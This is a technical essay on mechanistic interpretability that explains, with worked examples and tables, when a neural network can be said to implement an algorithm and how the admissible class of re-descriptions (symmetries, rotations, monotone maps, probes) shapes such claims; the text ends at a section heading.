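# When a neural network counts as implementing a known algorithm: which transformations an interpretability claim may allow

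## What does it mean to say that a network implements an algorithm?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets. Nobody writes down the steps a trained network takes to get from a question to an answer, and reading the weights seldom reveals them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps and describe them in terms people can understand. Its findings often take the form "this network implements that algorithm". For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) claims that Llama, Meta's family of language models, uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year.

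A claim that a network implements an algorithm is almost never literal. The network contains only long lists of numbers, and a researcher has to supply a way of reading them, such as rotating a list, grouping some entries and ignoring the rest. The full claim is therefore that a network N implements an algorithm A *up to* some class C of permitted re-descriptions, though authors often don't mention C.

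### Functions and algorithms

A function fixes which output goes with which input. An algorithm also fixes the steps in between. Suppose the task is to decide whether a list of n whole numbers, each between 1 and n, contains every number exactly once. Two procedures do it:

1. Sort the list, then check that it reads 1, 2, …, n.
2. Look for a number that occurs twice, and answer yes if there is none.

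The second procedure works because n numbers drawn from n possibilities must use them all if none repeats. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which procedure produced them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to handle lists of ten. Four of them sort and two count. They then generated a hundred variants of each transformer. All six hundred variants get at least 96% of cases right, so test scores alone would not show which ones sort.

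"Computes the same function as" is an *equivalence relation* on programs: every program matches itself, if P matches Q then Q matches P, and if P matches Q and Q matches R then P matches R. An equivalence relation divides its objects into non-overlapping *equivalence classes*, and a property is *invariant* if it doesn't change when one member of a class replaces another. It would be convenient if some equivalence relation on programs captured "same algorithm". *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) points out that sameness of function is far too coarse, because it puts an efficient method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network in the same class as a brute-force search through every possibility. Identity of code is too fine, because renaming a variable would create a new algorithm.

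In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky defines algorithms as equivalence classes of programs, but concedes that the choice of equivalence relation is subjective. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no equivalence relation correctly captures when two programs express the same algorithm. For example, Euclid found greatest common divisors by repeated subtraction, whereas textbooks usually give a version that uses division. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", yet the subtraction version is slower and can be carried out by a child who cannot divide.

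Their more damaging examples are chains of small changes. The sorting method quicksort begins by picking one element of the list as a pivot, and a common variant picks the median of three elements. It could use five elements instead, or seven, and no single increase seems to make a new algorithm. But if the number grows until the pivot is the median of the whole list, finding the pivot is practically as hard as the sorting it was meant to help with. If each step preserves the algorithm but the whole chain does not, then "same algorithm" is not transitive and therefore not an equivalence relation.

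This argument rests on cases and intuitions, and it does not rule out weaker definitions. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) offers a family of relations, each of which captures the intuition to some degree. Blass and colleagues expect different purposes to yield different notions of sameness. For example, someone short of memory cares about storage, while someone writing a proof cares about the underlying idea. Without a settled, all-purpose notion of "the same algorithm", a researcher who claims that a network implements an algorithm has to state which steps the network is supposed to carry out and which differences the claim ignores.

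### Algorithms as causal models

The standard way to spell out the steps is to write the algorithm as a *causal model*: a set of variables, and for each variable a rule that computes its value from the values of others. A small task serves as the running example. *Hierarchical equality* presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. As a formula, the answer is

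(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4),

so two matching pairs give True, two mismatched pairs give True, and one of each gives False. Psychologists have used the task since the 1980s as a test of abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees pass it, pigeons have not been seen to, and some theorists held that neural networks could not generalise on it in the right way.

Several algorithms compute this one function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compare three:

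- *Both equalities*: compute B1 = (x1 = x2) and B2 = (x3 = x4), then check whether B1 and B2 agree.
- *Left equality*: compute only B1 as a separate step, then get the answer from B1, x3 and x4 in one go.
- *First argument*: copy x1 into a variable, then get the answer from that copy and the other three inputs.

The algorithms differ only in their intermediate variables, so we can't tell them apart by their outputs alone. We need an *intervention*, which overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value while everything downstream runs as usual. Forcing B1 to True in the first algorithm makes the answer depend only on the second pair, whatever x1 and x2 are.

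An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, and takes the forced value from the source. We run the algorithm on the source and note the value of B1, then run it on the base with B1 held at that value. The result is what the output on the base would have been if the first pair had stood in the relation it has in the source.

A network is a causal model too. Its variables are its *neurons*, each holding one number (its *activation*), and its rules come from the weights. The neurons form *layers*, each computed from the one before. The list of activations at one layer for one input is the *hidden state*. A transformer cuts text into pieces called tokens and has one hidden state per token at each layer. Because hidden states are values of variables, a researcher can swap parts of them between runs, exactly as with B1. The researcher must still say which part of the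 hidden state corresponds to B1.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a network for hierarchical equality with thirteen neurons: four inputs, two layers of four, and one output. Let the inputs be 0 or 1. Every neuron after the inputs applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first layer holds

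ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4), ReLU(x4 − x3).

If x1 and x2 are equal, the first two neurons are both 0. Otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. So the first equality holds exactly when the first two neurons are equal, and the second holds exactly when the other two are equal.

Write p for the sum of the first two neurons and q for the sum of the last two. Then p is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it does not, and q does the same for the second pair. The second layer holds

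ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p, q,

and the output neuron adds these up with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 before applying ReLU once more. The first two terms together make |p − q|, so the output is ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)). An output of 0 means True, and anything above 0 means False.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
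| same | different | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | False |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | False |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | True |

The network therefore computes the right function. (With inputs of 0 and 1, |p − q| alone would have been enough. The −0.99 weights matter once inputs take more values, because two mismatched pairs can then differ by different amounts.)

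To claim that the network also implements the "both equalities" algorithm, we have to specify how its neurons correspond to the algorithm's variables. We can let the first two neurons of layer one stand for B1, which is True when they are equal. The other two stand for B2 in the same way, the output neuron stands for the answer, and we ignore the second layer. This reading discards information about which of the two inputs was larger, because the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the first two neurons both count as "B1 is False". These states belong to one equivalence class, and replacing one with the other does not change the output.

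An example interchange intervention uses the base input (1, 1, 1, 0), where only the first pair matches, and the source input (0, 1, 0, 0), where only the second pair matches. The answer for both inputs is False.

- On the base, layer one is (0, 0, 1, 0).
- On the source, layer one is (0, 1, 0, 0).
- Put the source's first two values into the base run, and layer one becomes (0, 1, 1, 0).
- Now p = 1 and q = 1, so layer two is (0, 0, 1, 1).
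- The output is ReLU(−0.99 − 0.99) = 0, which means True.

The algorithm gives the same answer. On the base input, B1 is True and B2 is False. Replacing B1 with its value from the source input, False, makes B1 and B2 equal, so the algorithm's answer is True. The match is stronger evidence because neither input produces True when run normally, so the network cannot have reached True by repeating the source's answer.

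The same calculation covers every possible swap in this network, which matters because one successful swap proves little. Everything after layer one depends only on p and q, and swapping the first two neurons changes p exactly as the algorithm's swap changes B1. So all 256 combinations of base and source pass for B1, and by symmetry all 256 pass for B2. Larger cases have to be checked by computer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a bigger network built for the same task, with three shapes as possible objects, and verifies it in code. That network has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of base and source for swapping one variable and 531,441 combinations for swapping both from separate sources.

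The small network also shows that a claim of this kind can fail. The "first argument" algorithm needs x1 to survive as an intermediate value, but layer one outputs four zeros for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). In the algorithm, with (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base, copying x1 from the first input leaves the answer True, while copying it from the second changes the answer to False. No way of reading the hidden layers can make the claim true, because they no longer contain x1.

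### The general claim

Someone designed that network so that each variable would have its own neurons. A trained network usually has *distributed encodings*, in which one variable is spread over many neurons that also carry other variables. In a toy case from *Causal Abstraction*, two neurons store two bits, x1 and x2, along axes tilted by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) gives the hidden state (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) gives (0.34, 0.94). Neither neuron alone encodes x1. Copying the first neuron's value from the second input into the first gives the state (0.34, −0.34), which no input produces. But if we rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are exactly x1 and x2. We can then replace x1 without changing x2, rotate forward again, and run the rest of the network.

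The rotation here is an *alignment map*: an invertible transformation that re-describes hidden states so that the algorithm's variables occupy separate coordinates. With it the general form of the claim can be written down. N implements A up to C if

**there is a map in class C under which N's steps match A's.**

"Match" means that, for every base, every source and every intermediate variable V of A, the following two outputs are the same:

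- N's output on the base, after the coordinates assigned to V take their values from the source;
- A's output on the base, after V takes its value from the source.

When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the condition also requires the network to compute the same function as the algorithm. Formal theories of causal abstraction, which define when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another, add requirements and ways to score a partial match.

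When the definition requires "a map in class C", whether a network implements an algorithm can depend on which maps C allows. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit whose middle layer has two variables, D1 and D2. D1 is (x1 = x2). D2 is the final answer, computed from all four inputs, and the output copies D2 without using D1. If C allows only the grouping of existing variables, this circuit does not implement the "both equalities" algorithm, because swapping D1 never changes the output, though under the algorithm it should.

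If C instead contains every invertible map, we can keep D1 and replace D2 with a new variable E = (D1 = D2). This change is invertible because D2 = (D1 = E), and in normal running E always equals (x3 = x4). If we change D1 while holding E fixed and then translate back, D2 becomes (new D1 = E), which is what the algorithm gives. The same circuit now passes every test. Geiger and colleagues accept that it implements the algorithm in this bare sense, but grant that one might feel strongly that it does not. Sutter and colleagues proved that with C unrestricted, and under mild assumptions, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies C.

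### Implementing is not being the same

Implementation runs one way, from the more detailed thing to the less detailed, so it is not an equivalence in the strict sense. The thirteen-neuron network implements the "both equalities" algorithm, but the algorithm does not implement the network, since it does not record which of x1 and x2 was larger. Researchers often describe the relation as a kind of sameness anyway. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, presents causal abstraction as defining an "equivalence" between network and algorithm. Blass and colleagues noticed the same slip in ordinary talk about programs. Someone who works out what a tangled piece of code does may say it is "just the same as" some abstract procedure, but would concede, if pressed, that the code merely implements it.

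Equivalence relations do arise when we compare two algorithms or two networks, rather than a network and an algorithm. Sun and Toneva propose that two algorithms are the same if every network that implements one also implements the other. For networks, implementing exactly the same algorithms is an equivalence relation, but sharing at least one algorithm is not, because network A may share one algorithm with network B, and B a different one with network C, while A and C share none.

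Two encodings, such as the upright and the tilted way of storing x1 and x2, count as the same if some map in C turns one into the other. For this to be an equivalence relation, C has to include the map that changes nothing, the reverse of every map it contains, and the result of applying any two of its maps in succession. Rotations meet these conditions, as do invertible linear maps, which can also stretch and skew, and invertible maps of every kind. Each successive family puts more encodings into a single class.

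## Which changes of description should a claim survive?

A network's weights contain more detail than its computation needs. If we change the weights in one place, a matching change elsewhere can cancel the effect and leave every output the same. Such a combined change is called a *symmetry* of the network. We start with symmetries because a claim about how a network computes something should not depend on which of several interchangeable sets of weights it has.

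### Changes that leave the computation intact

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the symmetries of common architectures. The simplest is to reorder the neurons in a layer. Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W1, applies ReLU to each entry, and passes the result to a second matrix W2. Let P be a matrix that reorders the entries of a list. ReLU treats every entry separately and in the same way, so it makes no difference whether we reorder before it or after it:

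W2 P⁻¹ ReLU(P W1 x) = W2 P⁻¹ P ReLU(W1 x) = W2 ReLU(W1 x).

The four neurons in the first layer of the hierarchical-equality network can be ordered in 24 ways. The network gives the same answers by the same steps in every ordering.

We can also rescale the value a ReLU neuron holds. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying the weights into a neuron by c and dividing the weights out of it by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Doubling the weights into the first neuron of the small network makes it hold 2 ReLU(x1 − x2), and halving its outgoing weights restores the original sum p. The factor has to be positive because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). The S-shaped function tanh, which many older networks use in place of ReLU, allows a sign flip but no other rescaling.

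Transformers have more freedom than this because of their *attention heads*, the parts that copy information from one token to another. A head turns the hidden state x of the current token into a "query" Qx, and the hidden state y of another token into a "key" Ky. The dot product of query and key sets how much the head takes from the other token. What it takes is a "value" Vy, which a further matrix O turns into a contribution to the current token. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace Q by AQ and K by (Aᵀ)⁻¹K without changing a single dot product:

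(AQx)ᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹Ky = xᵀQᵀ Aᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹ Ky = (Qx)ᵀ(Ky).

Similarly, for any invertible B, replacing V by BV and O by OB⁻¹ does not change the product OV. Only the products QᵀK and OV affect what the head does, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses heads through these products.

Many recent models restrict the first of these freedoms because they use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation happens after Q and K and before the dot product, so A has to commute with it. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that plain rescaling of a head's queries and keys still works in these models, and that the freedom in V and O is unaffected.

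The last symmetry involves the whole network at once. The *residual stream* is a running total that a transformer keeps for each token. Every layer reads from it through some matrices and adds its result back through others. Let R be a rotation (mirror flips count as rotations here, since they also preserve lengths and angles), so that RᵀR = I. Replace every reading matrix W by WRᵀ, and every writing matrix U by RU. Then

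- reading gives WRᵀ(Rx) = Wx, as before;
- writing gives Rx + RUa = R(x + Ua), the rotated version of the old total.

Every layer receives exactly what it received before the rotation. *ARO* (2026) stresses that this symmetry couples all the layers, because the rotation must be applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, whereas the changes to queries and keys stay within one head.

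Whether rotating the stream by R leaves the network's function exactly unchanged depends on normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so R must leave that direction fixed (Karasan, 2026, *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*). Both kinds usually then multiply each entry by its own learned gain. A rotation would mix entries with different gains, so engineers fold the gains into the next matrix.

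If the gains stay where they are, far fewer changes are allowed. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that an RMSNorm model whose coordinates have distinct gains then allows only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. A LayerNorm model allows only reordering them and flipping all the signs together. When Sweeney applied random permitted changes to seven models, their outputs moved by little more than 0.0001. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved its outputs by more than 100.

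These freedoms have practical uses. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates Llama 2 models before compressing them to 4 bits per number. The rotation removes extreme values from the hidden states without changing the model's output, which makes the compression less damaging. Two copies of one model can therefore be in use at the same time with entirely different numbers in their hidden states.

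### Why some bases are special all the same

We cannot rotate everywhere, because ReLU acts on each entry separately and so ties the computation to particular axes. Applied to (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call a basis, or choice of axes, *privileged* when something in the architecture encourages features (properties of the input that the network represents) to line up with those axes. On their account, the neurons in a transformer's ReLU-like layers have a privileged basis. The residual stream, queries, keys and values do not, so it makes little sense to interpret their coordinates individually.

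In practice, the residual stream does have special coordinates. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates hold values up to twenty times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights. They measured kurtosis, a statistic that grows when a few values are much more extreme than the rest. Kurtosis should be 3 if features point in arbitrary directions. It was far above 3 in the trained model, and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same hidden states.

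Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then tested possible causes of the outliers one at a time. A model whose LayerNorm did not depend on the axes had the same outliers, or slightly worse ones. Randomly rotating that model barely changed its loss (its average prediction error), and training from a different random seed changes the loss much more. Models trained with fixed rotations between the stream and the layers performed just as well as normal ones, which is evidence against the idea that networks need the special axes to limit rounding errors. The remaining candidate was Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. They suspected Adam was the cause but did not claim to have proved it.

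Adam scales the step for each weight by a running average of that weight's squared *gradient*, which measures how strongly the loss responds to the weight. Squaring entries one by one commutes with reordering them and removes their signs, but it does not commute with a rotation. Singh (2026) concludes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that Adam reaches equivalent networks from two starting points that differ by a reordering with sign flips, but generally not from two that differ by a rotation. Plain gradient descent and the newer optimizer Muon reach equivalent networks in both cases. Singh trained copies of a transformer whose query and key matrices differed at the start only by a rotation within each head. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training their products QᵀK differed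 by 56% of their size.

In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested the suspicion about the residual stream directly. They trained the same 12-million-weight model on simple children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent. With Adam, the kurtosis climbed to more than 100 above the expected value. With gradient descent, it stayed at the expected value, although training took about sixteen times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call this conclusive, which seems too strong for a test on one small model, but the result is what we would expect from Singh's algebra.

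A basis can therefore be special for two different reasons. ReLU makes the axes matter to the computation, because rotating its input changes what the network computes. Adam makes features line up with the axes during training, but the trained network would compute the same function in any other basis. So an outlier in coordinate 17 of the residual stream is evidence about how the weights were trained, and may be a useful hint about where to look, but it isn't a step in an algorithm.

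### Claims that change under a symmetry

Suppose a claim is true of a network but false of a copy whose hidden states are all rotated. Every layer receives the same inputs in both networks, and corresponding interventions have the same effects. The claim may still be true of a particular file of weights, but it is about how those weights were written down rather than about the computation.

Some published methods produce claims that don't survive a relabelling of the residual stream's coordinates. Researchers often report a list of the coordinates that matter most for some behaviour. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of four language models, which changed their outputs by no more than about 0.00002, and recomputed such lists. The new top ten had no entries in common with the old one, but all ten matched once the labels were mapped back. The claim that a direction in the residual stream has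 a certain effect therefore survives the relabelling, unlike the claim that coordinate 17 has that effect.

Kim's example is more consequential, because it ends in a damaged model. Some methods rank attention heads by the size of the gradients of their weights, and delete the heads with the lowest scores. If we multiply a head's query matrix by c and divide its key matrix by c, the query gradient shrinks by the factor c and the key gradient grows by it. The head's squared score becomes

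a c² + b / c²,

where a and b are the squared sizes of the original key and query gradients. We can make this as large as we like without altering a single prediction. Since every head has its own c, we can push the scores up one after another into any order we want, which is in essence Kim's proof that every ranking of the heads is attainable. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the top three heads before and after such a change typically had only one member in common. In the worst case, two versions of one sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but the method chose different heads to delete in four places out of 22. One pruned model then got 94.84% of cases right and the other 50.92%, on a task where guessing gets about half.

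Some gradient-based scores don't have this defect. If a score multiplies each weight by its gradient, the factors c and 1/c cancel. Gradients with respect to the input are also unchanged, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

Karasan found the same fault in one method for estimating how many dimensions a set of hidden states effectively occupies. The method compares the hidden states with a copy in which the values of each coordinate are shuffled independently of the other coordinates. Shuffling destroys the correlations between coordinates, and those correlations depend on the axes. A rotation therefore changes the shuffled copy, even though it leaves the spread of the real data unchanged. In a controlled comparison, 1,141 of 1,200 texts received a different count after a rotation that did not change the model's output.

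Karasan and Kim both justify their tests by pointing out that the network's *function* has not changed. Claims about algorithms need a stricter justification, because a transformer that sorts and one that looks for repeats can compute the same function. If we required a claim's truth to depend only on a network's function, we would have to reject every claim about which algorithm the network uses. The symmetries above are much narrower because they preserve every step, up to a known change of coordinates, as well as the answer.

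How closely a network's function determines its steps depends on the type of network. Zhao and colleagues report theorems that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights, apart from reordering and sign flips, so the function practically fixes the computation. The function determines less about the weights of a ReLU network. For example, the neuron ReLU(ax + b) is 0 for every input x when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1, but no reordering or rescaling turns one pair of weights into the other.

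Barbiero and colleagues have proposed defining interpretability itself by such symmetries. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that their proposal does not show how violating a symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. It also warns that preferring the symmetries people find natural may confine researchers to the places where it is easiest to look. Kim's pruned classifier partly answers the first objection, but the second remains unanswered.

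What the argument does deliver is a minimum for the admissible class C. Suppose a map φ picks out the variable B1 in the residual stream of some network. In the copy rotated by R, the map that picks out B1 is φRᵀ. If C contained φ but not φRᵀ, the claim would hold for the network and might fail for its copy. So C has to grow until it absorbs the symmetries of the place we are looking at:

- among ReLU neurons, reorderings and positive rescalings;
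- in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model with its gains folded in, all rotations;
- within an attention head's queries and keys (without rotary embeddings) or its values, all invertible linear maps.

The symmetry argument sets no upper limit on the changes of description a claim may survive. A layer of ReLU neurons has no rotational symmetry, but a variable could still be spread over several of those neurons, and we cannot decide from symmetry whether to count it.

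### A rotated version of the small network

We can build such a case from the hierarchical-equality network. Call its first-layer neurons h1 to h4, so that h1 and h2 stand for B1 and the other two for B2. After ReLU, we store

m1 = (h1 + h3)/√2 and m3 = (h1 − h3)/√2

in the places of h1 and h3. Just before the second layer we undo this, with h1 = (m1 + m3)/√2 and h3 = (m1 − m3)/√2. All later values are the same as in the original network.

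Take the base input (1, 0, 0, 0), where only the second pair matches, and the source input (0, 0, 1, 0), where only the first pair matches. The network answers "different" to both, since in each case one pair matches and the other doesn't. If the algorithm takes B1 from the source, both of its pairs match, and it answers "same". To repeat this in the network, we copy the first two stored values from the source into the base:

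| | First value (m1) | Second (h2) | Third (m3) | Fourth (h4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Source | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Base after the swap | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The first two values are the same in base and source, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs "different". If we rotate back before swapping, the base state is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the source state is (0, 0, 1, 0), so the swap produces (0, 0, 0, 0). Then p and q are both 0 and the network outputs "same", as the algorithm does.

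This pair of inputs is one of 82, out of 256 possible combinations of base and source, that give the wrong answer if we swap the stored values directly. None do if we rotate back first. A researcher whose class C included rotations would therefore report a perfect match, while one whose C contained only groups of neurons would report a match of 68% and might conclude that the network does something loosely related to the algorithm.

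In this example, the network itself undoes the mixing before it uses the values, so the researcher's rotation does not add the structure we claim to find. More generally, the next layer starts with a matrix, which can undo any invertible linear change. That is a reason to treat linear maps more leniently than others, though whether trained networks store their variables linearly is an empirical question.

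Some claims remain false even if we allow rotations. The network still doesn't implement the "first argument" algorithm, because the first layer loses x1 and no rotation can recover it.

### Quantities that keep only their order

A *monotone reparametrization* replaces a single stored number with an increasing function of itself, whereas a rotation mixes several stored numbers. It preserves order but generally not differences or sums. For instance, a network might store the square of a nonnegative cost where the algorithm stores the cost itself.

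If the only remaining step is to pick the cheaper of two routes, the squares of their costs work as well as the costs themselves, because for positive costs a is less than b exactly when a² is less than b². Squares also work for sorting a list of positive numbers or finding its largest entry. Tests of equality allow even more transformations, since any relabelling works if it gives different values different labels.

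Applying an increasing function to each term can change which of two sums is larger. Suppose that one route has two legs of length 3 and 3, and another has legs of length 1 and 4.5. The totals are 6 and 5.5, so the second route is shorter. If we square each length before adding, the totals are 9 + 9 = 18 and 1 + 20.25 = 21.25, and the first route looks shorter. A claim that a network "adds up the lengths of the legs, up to an increasing function of each length" would therefore cover a network that picks the wrong route.

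What we need is that the transformation carries through the operations. Let f be an operation of the algorithm and g the change of description. Then there should be an operation f* on the stored values for which

g(f(a, b)) = f*(g(a), g(b)).

Transforming the result of f must give the same value as applying f* to the transformed inputs. If g is invertible, a suitable f* always exists, because we can undo g, apply f, and apply g again. For squared costs this gives f*(a, b) = (√a + √b)², which turns 9 and 9 into 36, and 1 and 20.25 into 30.25, so the second route still has the lower total. But a network that did this to its stored values would not be adding them. The condition therefore restricts a claim only if the claim specifies which operation the network performs. If that operation is addition, then f* must also be addition, and the only increasing functions with g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b)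 are multiplications by a positive constant.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since log(ab) = log a + log b. A network that stores log a and log b and adds them therefore multiplies a and b under this description, as a slide rule does, provided both numbers are positive. If C includes logarithms, the network both multiplies and adds, so the claim that it multiplies no longer rules out the claim that it adds. Someone who wants to keep the two apart has to exclude logarithms from C or specify the form in which the numbers enter and leave the computation.

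Measurement theory met this problem long before interpretability did. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales of measurement by their admissible transformations, the changes that lose nothing the scale is meant to record:

- A *nominal* scale only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts, and allows any one-to-one relabelling.
- An *ordinal* scale records order, like the hardness of minerals, and allows any increasing function.
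- An *interval* scale also records how differences compare. It allows a change of unit and a change of zero, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit.
- A *ratio* scale has a fixed zero, like length, and allows only a change of unit.

On Stevens's view, a statement about measurements is meaningful only if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test in Celsius: 20 °C is twice 10 °C, but the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. Interpretability claims are closely analogous. Critics of Stevens have long asked who decides what a scale is meant to record, which can be hard to settle for a questionnaire. For a network, we can at least check how later layers use a number the network computes.

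The output of a ReLU neuron that feeds into weighted sums behaves like a ratio scale, because the only change we can make to it and then cancel is multiplying it by a positive factor. A softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities, by contrast depends only on the differences between the scores. Zhao and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant becomes a common factor that cancels in the division.

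The type of scale can also depend on which comparisons the algorithm makes. Adding 3 to the cost of every leg raises the total cost of every two-leg route by 6, so the order of those routes stays the same. But the same change can reverse the order of routes with different numbers of legs. A single leg costing 5 costs more than two legs costing 2 each, but after the change the single leg costs 8 and the two legs cost 10 in total. An algorithm that compares routes with different numbers of legs therefore needs costs on a ratio scale, while an interval scale is enough if the routes all have the same number of legs.

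### From no changes to every invertible change

Enlarging C can reverse a verdict, and not only between groups of neurons and rotations. Take again the circuit whose output copies D2 and ignores D1. It matches the "both equalities" algorithm once C contains every invertible map, but with linear maps alone it cannot. Suppose that the circuit stores D1 and D2 as 0 or 1, and that the output asks whether D2 is above one half. After any linear change of coordinates, a swap makes the new D2 a sum s + b, where s depends only on the source and b only on the base. Pick one source where B1 is True and one where it is False, and likewise two bases for B2. To follow the algorithm,

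- s(True) + b(True) and s(False) + b(False) must both be above one half;
- s(True) + b(False) and s(False) + b(True) must both be at or below it.

But the two lines contain the same four numbers, so they have the same total, and that total can't be both above 1 and not above 1.

The table below lists the classes of transformations roughly from strictest to loosest. The order is only rough because increasing functions of single neurons and rotations do not contain each other. When one class contains another, anything that refutes a claim for the larger class also refutes it for the smaller. A wrong answer on an ordinary input refutes the claim for every class, so the last column lists only the other results that would refute it.

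| Changes in C | What they preserve | What the claim gives up | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Which neuron holds which value, and in what units | Nothing | The variable sits in another neuron or has other units |
| Reordering and positive rescaling of neurons | Which values share a neuron; zero and sign | The numbering of neurons; units | Swaps fail for every grouping of neurons, as in the rotated network |
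| An increasing function of each neuron's value | The order of values within a neuron | Differences, ratios and sums | A neuron ranks two inputs differently from the algorithm's variable |
| Rotations | Lengths, angles and distances | Individual neurons | Swaps fail for every choice of perpendicular directions |
| Invertible linear maps | Straight lines, flat subspaces and their dimensions | Lengths and angles | Swaps fail for every split into linear subspaces, as with D1 and D2 |
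| Every invertible map | Which hidden states differ from each other | All geometry | Two inputs share a hidden state although the algorithm needs different values for them, as with x1 |

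## What does it show that a variable can be read out of a network?

Before asking whether a network uses a variable such as B1, researchers usually check whether its hidden states contain the variable at all. The standard tool is a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict the variable from hidden states. Probing for B1 takes four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the hidden state at one layer for each.
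2. Label each hidden state with the value the algorithm gives B1 on that input.
3. Leave the network's weights alone, and train the probe to predict the labels from the hidden states.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on inputs that it did not see in training.

The commonest kind is the linear probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes as

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers the probe learns, and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction. For a yes/no variable this amounts to a weighted sum and a threshold. In the thirteen-neuron network for hierarchical equality, the first two neurons of layer one add up to 0 when B1 is True and to 1 when it is False. A linear probe that adds them and compares the sum with one half therefore reads B1 perfectly.

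No linear probe can read B1 from the raw inputs. If we hold x3 and x4 fixed, the probe's scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as its scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no threshold can separate the first two from the other two. For the same reason, a linear probe cannot read the final answer in layer one, but it can in layer two. In this network, we can therefore use a linear probe to find the layer where each variable first appears in a simple form.

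### The probe family fixes what counts as the same

Suppose a probe f reads B1 from the hidden state h, and someone re-encodes h with an invertible map φ. A probe that first undoes φ and then applies f reads B1 from the new hidden state just as well. If the family of probes we allow always contains this second probe, our results can't tell the two encodings apart. Choosing a probe family is therefore also a way of choosing the admissible class C:

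- Thresholds on single neurons give the same results after we reorder the neurons or apply an increasing function to each.
- Linear probes give the same results after any invertible linear map, because W absorbs the map.
- Linear probes with a penalty on large weights are sure to give the same results only after a rotation, since other linear maps change how large the weights have to be.
- Unrestricted probes give the same results after every invertible map.

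Researchers also use small neural networks as probes. The first matrix of such a probe absorbs any linear map, and wider probes can undo more non-linear maps.

However, probes and alignment maps don't match perfectly, because a variable can sit in a linear subspace even when a linear probe fails to read it. If we swap x1 and x2 together from a source input into a base input, the answer changes exactly as it would if we had swapped B1. By the definition of an implementation claim, the pair (x1, x2) therefore already holds B1 with no change of coordinates, although no linear probe can read B1 there. An alignment map only has to give a variable its own coordinates, while a linear probe also needs a flat boundary between the variable's values.

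### An unrestricted probe reads everything

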